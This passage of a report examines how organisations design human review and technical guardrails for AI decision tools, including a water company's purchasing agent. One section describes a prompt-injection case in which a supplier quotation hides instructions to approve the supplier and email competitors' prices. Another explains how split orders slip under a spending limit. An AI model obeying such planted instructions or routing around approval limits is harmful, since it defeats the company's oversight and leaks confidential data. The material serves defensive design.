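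It is also hard to prove that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems. Governments that want to save money might buy the same software without the rules, leaving the people affected with less protection. Green shows that policies rely on human oversight to answer serious objections, but he doesn't show what agencies would have done without the rules. His critics also lack this evidence, so they can't show that a weak rule protected anyone.

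Laux accepts much of the evidence that human overseers are unreliable, so he designs institutions that don't depend on trusting them. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their terms, and having groups decide instead of individuals. These measures would address incompetence and bad incentives, but they take time that the insurer's reviewers don't have.

A drawback of Green's proposal is that an agency would have to keep its existing process until it proved that oversight of the algorithm works. The existing process may be equally untested and, as in Colorado, worse. A limited trial with a stopping rule, as in MASAI, would let the agency gather the evidence before committing to either system.

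## Presenting a recommendation so that people can judge it

Once an organisation has decided which cases a person reviews, it has to design the reviewer's screen. The order of the information, the number of options and the effort it takes to disagree can all change a decision, even if the forecast stays the same.

### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

People who see a recommendation before they have thought about a case tend to start from it and adjust too little, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice:

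weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate).

Suppose the water company's planner puts a pump's risk at 20%, then sees the platform's figure of 10% and settles on 15%. Her weight of advice is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (she ignored the platform) to 1 (she adopted its figure). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's estimates an average weight of 0.51, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave a human expert the same estimated weight as a personal AI assistant, 0.55.

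The timing of AI output can also change how much it influences people. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read customer reviews and an AI summary before giving ratings. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

One remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

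*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that later work usually cites. It analyses the answers of 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace and with what. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click a button to see it.

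| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced blind acceptance but didn't improve overall results. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs chose the right ingredient slightly less often, about 67% of the time compared with 72%. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

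Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking gave a fully correct answer, including the best replacement, 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. It also cites a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues in which people who saw only part of the AI's solution followed fewer wrong answers than people who got no explanation. Showing the complete solution worked better still.

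Professionals who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's don't necessarily stick to it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. The two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and the clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those. They were right in 96% of the cases where they switched and 32% of those where they didn't.

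A language model can be anchored too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of two ways. One group could use the AI from the start. The other diagnosed each case with ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the chat for a second opinion.

Doctors scored 75% with ordinary sources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%.

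The model's second opinions were not fully independent of the doctor's answers, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. In 48% of sampled cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had not seen any. Newer models may be less affected, but a platform can avoid the problem by storing the reviewer's judgement and withholding it from the model until the model has answered.

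### One recommendation, several options or only the evidence

A reviewer can act quickly on a single recommendation but has little to compare it with. If the screen also shows the expected cost of each option, she can see how much depends on the choice. A choice between options costing £800 and £560 deserves a different kind of attention from a choice between two that differ by £5.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that software should often make no recommendation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes his "evaluative AI" as presenting evidence for and against each possible outcome. An engineer who suspects a worn bearing could ask what supports that diagnosis and what contradicts it, then do the same for a leaking seal. She weighs the evidence herself, so the software gives her no single answer to accept blindly.

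This approach takes longer, and it withholds useful information if the model is better than the person at combining the evidence. The software still influences the decision through the evidence it selects. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence taken out of context could be highly persuasive, and note that few studies have tested the role of evidence in practice.

Evaluative AI therefore seems best suited to rare, serious decisions where the person has information the model lacks, such as whether to cut off a hospital's water for repairs. For a routine list of inspections, a recommendation that shows the costs of the alternatives is more practical.

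### Showing uncertainty

The screen can show a 10% risk as "about one in ten pumps like this will fail before their next service", so that staff remember that most flagged pumps will keep running.

People respond to displayed confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, which were chosen so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones. A confidence figure is therefore worth showing only if the company has checked it against outcomes. Even then it may not help, since Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

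If there are several possible answers, the platform can show a prediction set, which lists all the answers that remain plausible. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets with a known error rate. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four faults, and the company wants the set to include the true fault 90% of the time. Its analysts would take four steps:

1. Set aside 99 past faults that the model did not see in training.
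2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true fault. A high score means that the model was surprised.
3. Rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. (In general, with *n* cases and an error rate of *α*, the position is (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.)
4. For a new pump, include every fault whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

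If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every fault with a probability of at least 15%. For a pump with probabilities of 55% for the bearing, 25% for the seal, 12% for the motor and 8% for a blockage, the set is "bearing or seal". If the probabilities were 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, the set would contain all four faults, and the engineer would know that the model can't narrow them down.

The guarantee comes from the ranking. If the new pump comes from the same process as the 99 past cases, the score of its true fault is equally likely to take any place among the 100. The score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set includes the true fault. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

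The 90% guarantee is an average over many pumps, so the rate can be lower for some kinds of pump. If the sets include the true fault for 846 of 900 standard pumps (94%) but only 54 of 100 submerged ones (54%), the overall rate is still 90%. Sets that name a single fault may also be wrong more than 10% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ from the old ones, for example after the company installs new sensors. It also doesn't cover the engineer's final choice, because she can pick the wrong fault from a set that includes the right one.

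Prediction sets also don't account for costs. If a pump has a 10% risk of failure, a 90% set might contain only "will not fail" and leave out the outcome that justifies an inspection. Sets are more useful for deciding which spare parts a crew should carry.

Experiments suggest that prediction sets can help people in some conditions. In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that conformal sets helped people label images unlike those the model had trained on. On easy images, the sets were no better than showing the model's top answer, and sometimes worse.

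A language model's advice needs a different check, because there may be no past cases with known right answers. The model's stated confidence is a weak guide because, as Vardi and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, a model can express high confidence and then reverse its recommendation when asked again. They propose four tests for a choice between two options: repeating the question, reordering or rewording it without changing its meaning, adding plausible details, and extending it to related situations. If the choice changes in either of the first two tests, they consider the recommendation unsupported.

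In a trial on 100 questions, recommendations that passed more of the tests tended to match what independent people agreed on, significantly so for six of seven models. But agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, and a model can be consistently wrong. For the water company, the tests would be most useful as a filter that stops the screen from showing advice that changes with the order of the options.

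### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong recommendation sound convincing. In the pooled experiments described earlier, explanations were associated with better results than people achieved alone, but not with synergy, where people and AI together do better than either does alone.

The effort of checking may explain some of the difference. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), citing the same research, adds that explanations can also work by making the check more worthwhile. A paragraph about why a pump is at risk saves the planner little work if she has to search three systems to verify it. A link to the vibration chart, with the relevant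 week marked, lets her check in seconds.

An explanation should also reflect how the model reached its answer, which researchers call faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can misrepresent the model's decision process and give people unjustified confidence. The platform can test an input's importance by removing or replacing it and seeing how the output changes. If the forecast falls from 10% to 6% when a normal vibration reading replaces a high one, the screen can report that result. A language model's account of why vibration matters might be correct about the engineering but unrelated to how the forecast was produced.

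In an experiment, Warren and colleagues compared written explanations with access to the evidence itself. They showed 208 online participants eight claims, each with a verdict and certainty score from a small open language model. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group got neither. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

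| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Neither explanation measurably improved or worsened reliance on the AI's verdict, since the differences could be due to chance. But people with a written explanation opened clearly less of the evidence, perhaps because the summary seemed sufficient. Across all groups, participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source.

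Placing the evidence in the same window probably encouraged people to open it. Only three participants never opened a document, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people clicked on external links only 10% to 28% of the time. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved their decisions. The experiment also revealed a weakness in how people judge evidence. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated documents as more credible because they contained statistics.

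### Taking an override and its reason

If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires filling out a form, a planner with 30 cases left will accept more recommendations. The screen should make the two equally easy. Planners can give a one-click reason for every choice, or give reasons for all overrides and a random sample of acceptances.

The possible reasons should lead to different follow-up:

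- "The data are wrong" sends the record for correction.
- "I know something the forecast doesn't include" suggests a new input for the model.
- "The cost or rule is wrong" goes to the head of maintenance, who owns the decision.
- "I agree, but no crew is available" counts as a staffing problem, not an error by the software.

A reviewer may also want to change the forecast instead of rejecting the recommendation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests people wanted some control but not necessarily much.

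Letting the planner adjust forecasts can also introduce errors. If she lowers a correct 10% forecast to 5%, the pump falls below the 6.25% threshold for inspection and the company loses an expected £240. Limiting her changes to two percentage points in either direction would prevent this, because even 8% justifies an inspection. But it would also stop her from fully correcting a forecast that is badly wrong.

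A better design lets the user correct an input or add a fact, then recalculates the forecast and keeps the original in the decision record. If the model has no place for the new fact, the user can override the recommendation and give a reason. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied people's ability to contest or change AI advice, so a company should test any such design.

### Friction, goodwill and reported trust

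If the planner reviews 300 recommendations a month, a 30-second first judgement on each takes two and a half hours. The company could limit this step to pumps near the threshold, pumps with missing data, pumps whose failure would be especially expensive, and a random sample of the rest. If that came to 40 pumps a month, the step would take 20 minutes.

Friction can also make people dislike the software. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the people who enjoyed demanding thinking benefited most from cognitive forcing, but they trusted and liked those designs less than the ones that showed the suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, participants generally did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. A company that chose a design based on a satisfaction survey could therefore pick the one with which users miss the most AI errors.

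Raees and Papangelis explain why asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. Trust is a general attitude to a system, while reliance is seen in what a person does with each recommendation. Someone may trust software because it usually agrees with her, or distrust it and still have to use it. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 collected ratings of attitudes such as trust or confidence, but these ratings don't show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

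Trust ratings can be confusing, as Warren and colleagues' results show. Across all participants, those who reported higher trust tended to use the AI's verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43). Within each of the three groups, however, the paper reports that they tended to use them less (correlations between −0.17 and −0.35). Both could be true if the groups differed greatly in trust and reliance, but the experiment found no such differences, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

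In Everett and colleagues' trial, at least 95% of the doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily job, whichever way they had worked with it. But the AI's second opinion lowered the doctor's score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

### A screen for one pump

The water company could combine these choices on one screen. In this invented example, the forecast flags pump 204 at 10% risk, and the planner works through the screen from top to bottom.

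| Part of the screen | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Question | Should a crew inspect pump 204 this month? |
| Evidence for inspecting | Vibration rose from 2.9 to 4.1 mm/s in three weeks (link to chart), and the pump is 14 years old |
| Evidence against inspecting | The last inspection, in January, found no fault |
| Missing data | No vibration reading for six days, and the forecast never includes contractors' reports |
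| First judgement | Inspect, leave alone or take a hand-held reading |
| Forecast, shown after the first judgement | 10%, or about one in ten pumps like this if nobody inspects them |
| Explanation | With normal vibration, the forecast would be 6% |
| Expected cost of each option | Leave alone £800, inspect now £560, take a reading and then decide £528 |
| Recommendation | Take a reading today |
| Response | Accept, choose another option, correct the data or add a fact |

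The missing data change the recommendation, which would otherwise have been an immediate inspection. Suppose a hand-held reading costs £40 and would show whether the risk is 4% or 16%, which are equally likely. At 4%, the company would leave the pump alone, at an expected cost of £320. At 16%, it would inspect the pump, at an expected cost of £656 including any remaining failures. The average is £488, or £528 with the cost of the reading.

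The costs also show the planner how much she could lose by disagreeing. Inspecting at once costs only £32 more than taking a reading first, so she can reasonably send a crew if one is already next door. Leaving the pump alone would cost £272 more than taking a reading, so she needs a stronger reason to choose that.

If she opens the vibration chart, she might notice that the rise began on the day a crew replaced the sensor. She can then mark the readings as unreliable, and the platform recalculates the risk without them. If the new forecast is 6%, an immediate inspection no longer pays for itself. The decision record keeps both forecasts, her first judgement and the reason for the correction. An engineer can also check the sensor.

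## Limiting what the software can see and do

A clear interface helps a planner catch a bad recommendation, but a platform that can write to other systems can also do damage when nobody is watching. Guardrails are technical or procedural limits on what the platform may show, recommend or do. They should work even when the model is wrong and the reviewer is busy.

Suppose the water company has an AI agent that reorders spare parts. The agent may place orders of up to £5,000 by itself. It stages larger orders, meaning that it prepares them and a person decides whether to send them. It must also stop once its own orders reach £20,000 in a day. One morning it proposes buying eight motors at £900 each, a total of £7,200.

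### Following one order through the checks

| Check | What the motor order must satisfy | What the check stops | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | The agent may read stock levels and prices | Reading staff salaries | A wrong stock level |
| Permitted actions | "Create order" is on the agent's list | Changing a supplier's bank details | An order nobody needs |
| Validation | The item and supplier exist, and the quantity is between 1 and 50 | An order for 800 motors | An order for eight when the depot needs two |
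| Business limits | £7,200 is over £5,000, so a person must approve it | A large purchase without review | Several small purchases |
| Staging | The order waits, and the supplier receives nothing | Spending before the review | A plausible order based on bad data |
| Named approval | The purchasing manager accepts it | A duplicate that she recognises | An error that her screen doesn't show |
| Execution | The outgoing order matches the approved one | A price rise after approval | A supplier who delivers the wrong part |
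| Reversal | The supplier accepts a cancellation | The cost of a mistake noticed early | A mistake noticed after delivery |

Most of these checks establish whether the agent may order eight motors. Only the manager's approval asks whether the depot needs them.

Palantir's commercial platform, according to its documentation, bases data access on roles, purposes and markings. A role reflects someone's job. A purpose is the reason for the access, so an analyst might see crew members' home addresses to plan emergency call-outs but not to study overtime. A marking is a security label that stays with data as pipelines copy it. The platform works out these permissions for every request from a person or an agent. Administrators can restrict access to an agent's logs in the same way, which matters because a log may repeat confidential prices that the agent read.

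The next check is the list of permitted actions. Palantir's *Permissions* explains that, by default, users can edit new types of object only through defined actions. An administrator can allow direct edits and requests from other programs, but Palantir discourages this because it may expose more data than the task requires. At the water company, allowing them could also let an order bypass the conditions attached to "create order".

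Developers then choose which of these actions an agent can use. According to Palantir's *Tools*, each action can run automatically or wait for the user's confirmation. If the agent calls a function, it uses the latest version unless the developer specifies another. An update to the reorder calculation could therefore change what the agent buys, even if nobody has changed the agent.

Palantir's *Submission criteria* explains validation using the example of an airline changing the aircraft assigned to a flight. The change goes ahead only if the user belongs to the flight controllers' group and the aircraft is in operation when the user submits it. If either condition fails, the user sees a message explaining why, and the platform sends no notifications or webhooks.

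Validation can leave gaps. Each action has its own criteria, so if the company limits "create order" to £5,000 but forgets to limit "amend order", the agent could create an order for £900 and amend it to £9,000. Passing a format check is also weak evidence of quality. Palantir's *Exercise Summary* describes a training exercise that checks users' comments against a text pattern. A pattern can require 20 characters, but it can't ensure that the comment gives a sensible reason.

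### Who approves a staged order

Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* advises customers to let an action run automatically only if its purpose, potential impact and recovery path justify it. It recommends submitting consequential or ambiguous actions as proposals for a person to review. The reviewer sees the reason for the proposal, a preview of the change and a log of the model's steps. If she accepts, the platform carries out the action immediately.

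However, Palantir shows each open proposal for only 24 hours, and only to the automation's creator. At the water company, that person might be a developer with no authority over the purchasing budget, and a proposal made on Friday evening would disappear from view before Monday. So the company would have to build its own approval queue for the purchasing manager.

Creatio, another software supplier, offers more control over who approves an action. A company can let the person chatting with the agent confirm it, or send the request to a designated approver. If the user doesn't answer in time, the request goes to the approver. Confirmation by the user helps catch misunderstandings, but it isn't an independent check, since a clerk who asked for eight motors would be approving her own order.

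Buyers should ask what a supplier means by "staged", because the word has several meanings. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a rehearsal in which the software previews every change and makes none. Palantir's *Staged writes in AIP Logic* introduces a way of executing edits that is separate from human review.

An approval should apply only to the exact order the manager saw. If the price of the motors rises to £1,100 each before the platform sends the order, the total becomes £8,800, and the platform should ask for her approval again.

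### When an action can be undone

An "undo" button may work only in limited circumstances. Palantir's *Revert or undo actions* says that only the user who applied an action can revert it, and only from the success message that appears right afterwards. Undo also stops working once anyone edits the same object again, even if they change a different property.

More importantly, undo doesn't reverse notifications or webhooks. If the platform has already sent the motor order, undo removes the order from the platform's records, but the supplier keeps preparing the delivery. The agent might then detect a shortage and order the motors again. The company needs a separate "cancel order" action that contacts the supplier and changes the platform's records only after the supplier confirms.

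A delay can make an action easier to reverse. Fortanix, which sells software for managing encryption keys, keeps a destroyed key recoverable for a set period. The water company could hold routine orders for 30 minutes before sending them. This would not suit urgent repairs, and it helps only if someone looks at the orders during the delay.

### How small orders get around a £5,000 limit

Suppose a faulty stock record leads the agent to conclude that the company needs 40 motors, costing £36,000 in total. A single order would exceed the £5,000 limit, so the purchasing manager would have to approve it. But the agent could stay within the limit by placing eight orders for five motors each, at £4,500 per order.

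| Order | Value | Within the £5,000 limit? | Day's total if placed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £4,500 | Yes | £4,500 | Placed |
| Second | £4,500 | Yes | £9,000 | Placed |
| Third | £4,500 | Yes | £13,500 | Placed |
| Fourth | £4,500 | Yes | £18,000 | Placed |
| Fifth | £4,500 | Yes | £22,500 | Stopped by the daily limit |

The agent has spent £18,000 without approval, and would have spent all £36,000 if there were no daily limit. The limit caps its unapproved spending at £20,000 a day, for example four orders of £5,000. The split could be unintentional, because the agent orders separately for each depot or repeats a task that appeared to fail.

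The daily limit works only if the software applies this rule before each order:

today's total + value of this order ≤ £20,000.

If the software checks only whether today's total has already reached £20,000, it will allow the fifth order, because the total is still £18,000. In the worst case, the agent could spend almost £25,000. Two orders sent at the same moment can also exceed the limit. If the software checks both against a total of £13,500, both will pass and the total will reach £22,500. The software has to check the limit and reserve the money in one step, so that it checks the second order against the new total.

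The company also has to decide what counts as a day. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could spend £20,000 just before midnight and another £20,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this. An error that starts on Saturday morning and goes unnoticed until Monday morning could still cost £40,000, so reaching the limit should alert someone who is on duty. If the company runs three purchasing agents, they should share one limit, because with separate limits they could spend £60,000 a day between them.

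To catch splitting sooner, the company could apply the £5,000 limit to the total of all orders for the same item over seven days. The second order would bring that total to £9,000, so it would go to the manager. But she would also have to approve some legitimate repeat orders.

Spending limits don't always stop an agent from placing too many cheap orders. An agent that orders a £20 gasket 500 times spends £10,000, which is within both limits. A rate limit of, say, ten orders an hour would stop it much earlier.

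### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published guidance on limits of this kind, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, on 22 January 2026. The agency asks organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and prepare the people who will use the agents. One of the risks listed is "unauthorised actions", such as an agent going ahead without an approval that company policy requires.

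The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and making it follow a set procedure where one exists. Organisations should also be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Each agent should have its own identity, which may need to be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for any others that a user chooses, such as purchases above a set amount. The water company's £5,000 limit is an example of a user-chosen rule. A rule for unusual actions would also cover some purchases below that limit. If the company normally buys two motors at a time, an order for five would go to the manager even though it costs only £4,500.

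IMDA released a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It now recommends denying an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. Palantir's staged proposals have a similar effect, since nothing changes until someone accepts them.

The revised framework includes companies' case studies of their own systems. Dayos, which automates office work, divides IT requests into three tiers. Its agent handles password resets and access requests, which make up 60% of tickets, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. An engineer must approve fixes for another 30%. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

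Dayos describes everything in its first tier as fully reversible, but this seems doubtful for access requests. A company can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person may already have read or copied the data. Organisations should therefore judge reversibility by an action's consequences as well as by whether they can restore a setting.

### What language models add

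Like a reorder formula, a language model can use a wrong stock figure, but it can also invent one. IMDA warns that an invented figure could lead other agents to order too much or too little. The water company can reduce this risk by having the agent supply only an item code, which a function would use to read the stock level from the warehouse record and calculate the order quantity. Validation can reject an invented supplier, and checking the list of permitted actions can block a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

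A language model may also follow instructions hidden in the text it retrieves, a problem known as prompt injection. The model receives both the company's instructions and a supplier's quotation as text, and it can't reliably tell which to obey. Suppose a quotation includes an instruction for any AI system to treat the supplier as approved and email it the competitors' prices. The approved supplier list blocks the first request if the agent can't edit that list, but an agent that can read confidential prices and email anyone could still carry out the second.

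The company could divide this work between two agents. One would read quotations and return only an item code, a price and a delivery date. The other would compare prices and place orders without reading the quotations. IMDA recommends structured messages like these because free text can carry unintended instructions from one agent to another. A false price could still get through, but a hidden instruction would not fit any of the fields. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a system.

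Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in the same framework, keeps sensitive data away from its payroll agent. The agent sees reference numbers for employees, while their salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware. Terminal 3 says this eliminates the risk of the agent leaking the data. Before each monthly run, the human resources director also sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The ceiling would not catch every wrong payment, because an overpayment smaller than the margin would not exceed it.

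Agents can also have broader permissions than the people who use them. Suppose a depot clerk may spend up to £500, but the purchasing agent may spend up to £5,000. If the software checks only the agent's permissions, the clerk can have the agent place a £3,000 order that she could not place herself. She could also use it to find out confidential prices. An agent acting for a user should be able to do only what both are allowed to do, so the limit here should be £500. IMDA gives a similar rule of thumb, that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

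This is harder to apply when an agent works for several people or passes tasks to other agents. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle either case well. When the purchasing agent runs overnight without a user, the company should record that the agent acted under its own authority and name the manager responsible.

### Why a limit in a prompt is weaker

IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt, and prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces. If the company's prompt tells the agent never to place an order above £5,000 without approval, that instruction is only one of the inputs that shape the model's output, alongside the task, the conversation so far and any text it retrieves.

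Even a small failure rate adds up over many orders. If the agent obeys the instruction 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorised purchase over 1,000 orders that should go to the manager is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. An attacker can also keep rewording a hidden instruction until one version works.

A check in the ordering software compares the order's value with £5,000 and gives the same result however persuasive the text the agent read was. It can still fail if a programmer made a mistake or the agent has another way to place orders. The company can test for both in advance, but it can't test every sentence the agent might read.

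The open-source program mistral.rs, which runs language models, can enforce limits outside the model. Its *Permissions & approvals* documentation describes three settings for an agent's actions: run, ask a person or deny. An individual request can make the server's setting stricter but never looser. If the setting is "deny", the model can still generate a tool call, but the program won't run it.

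Instructions in the prompt are still useful, because an agent told the limit will propose fewer orders that the software rejects. A fixed rule is enough for a spending limit, but IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where fixed rules can't describe the risk, as with harmful content.

### Widening an agent's authority

As the Onyx example showed, Palantir suggests giving an agent more freedom as staff gain confidence in it. The company can also take that freedom back, and the change takes effect in all its workflows at once.

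Elastic, a search and security software company, describes a more limited way to extend an agent's authority. People first approve each proposed action. The software then runs the same action automatically, but only for a type of incident where it has proved reliable. People still review exceptions and audit samples, and the limits on permissions and time remain in place. The agent recommends an action, and ordinary workflow software pauses for approval and records the decision.

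The water company could follow this approach by raising the limit from £5,000 to £8,000 only for motors from one supplier. It should first compare past orders with what the depots used, and decide what would lower the limit again, such as two unnecessary orders in a month.

### What the limits cost

Every approval takes time, and people who are asked often can start approving without looking. Software suppliers often therefore offer an "always allow" option, but it can authorise more than the user expects. In Google's tool for Android programmers, permission for a broad action such as writing files also covers all related sub-tools, according to Android Developers' *Manage agent permissions*. Katalon, which makes software-testing tools, warns users that "always allow" approves every future change made through a tool, and advises against using it for tools that delete things.

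A more specific permission can reduce interruptions without removing the limit. The purchasing manager might approve up to ten motors a month from one supplier, at no more than £950 each. In another IMDA case study, permission to edit files in Tencent's coding assistant expires at the end of each session. The assistant can also prompt the user to approve a previously allowed command again if a new version looks suspicious.

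Cloudscape (2025), Amazon's guidance for interface designers, recommends matching the effort of approval to the risk. Routine actions need little effort, consequential actions need an explicit choice to approve or reject, and irreversible actions need an extra confirmation. An unusual request then looks different from the others, which gives the manager a reason to slow down.

If limits block too much legitimate work, staff will find ways around them. They might borrow a manager's login, split orders or buy parts by phone with a company card. Orders placed outside the platform don't count towards its daily limit. They may also be missing from the stock forecast, so the agent could buy the same parts again. Frequent workarounds are a reason to review the limits as well as to remind staff of the rules.

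### Emergency access

Suppose a flood damages a hospital's pump on a Saturday afternoon. A replacement costs £6,000, so the agent prepares the order for approval, but the purchasing manager is away. Denying the order by default protects the company's money but leaves the hospital at risk. An on-call approver would usually solve this, but the company also needs a way to act when nobody with the usual authority is available.

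IMDA recommends that permissions expire after a set time or session, with explicit routes for obtaining more authority. The framework doesn't set out a full emergency procedure, but the water company could build one on that principle:

- The duty manager opens an emergency, identifies the pump and gives a reason.
- The platform gives her, and not the agent, authority to spend up to £15,000 for four hours.
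- It alerts a second manager immediately, who can end the access but doesn't have to approve it first.
- The approved supplier list and the ban on changing bank details stay in force.
- The extra authority expires without anyone having to remember to remove it.

Only an authenticated person should be able to declare an emergency. If the agent could declare one after reading an urgent message, anyone who can message the agent could try to unlock the higher limit.

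On the next working day, someone who did not use the emergency access should review every action taken under it. The reviewer should ask whether the situation was urgent, whether the purchases matched the stated reason, and why the normal process was too slow. Staff should not face blame for an honest decision that later proves unnecessary, or they may hesitate in a real emergency.

The reviewer should also look for patterns. If duty managers used emergency access 12 times in a month and nine of the orders were for pumps costing between £5,000 and £7,000, the ordinary limit is probably too low for pumps. If one manager accounts for most of the uses, the company should find out whether her sites have more emergencies or she is avoiding approval.

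## Testing the platform before launch and monitoring it in use

Limits on spending and permissions reduce the damage from a bad recommendation, but they don't show whether the platform improves decisions. An organisation can test that in stages, and it should answer a question at each stage before taking more risk in the next.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | Whether the model predicts outcomes it has not seen | Whether live data arrive in time, or how staff respond |
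| Silent running | Whether the predictions hold up on live data, and how many cases the platform would flag | Whether showing the predictions helps |
| Trial with users | Whether people, the model or both together decide best | Rare failures and slow effects, such as loss of skill |
| Staged release | Whether the benefit survives normal workloads at other sites | The platform's effect, unless some sites wait |
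| Monitoring | Whether data, behaviour or results have changed | Why they changed |
| Practice withdrawal | Whether staff can work without the platform | How they would cope with a much longer outage |

Silent running means running a model on live data without showing its output to the people making decisions. It is the last chance to compare the model's predictions with outcomes the model has not influenced.

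The length of a silent run should depend on the number of outcomes, not the number of predictions. If the water company has 600 pumps and expects 15 failures in three months, anything from 8 to 23 failures would be consistent with a perfectly calibrated forecast. Three months would therefore be too short to check the probabilities, though long enough to find a broken data feed.

### What hospitals learned from Epic's sepsis model

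Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

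The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can get credit for recognising sepsis a doctor has already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis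 wasn't wrong but used a definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients.

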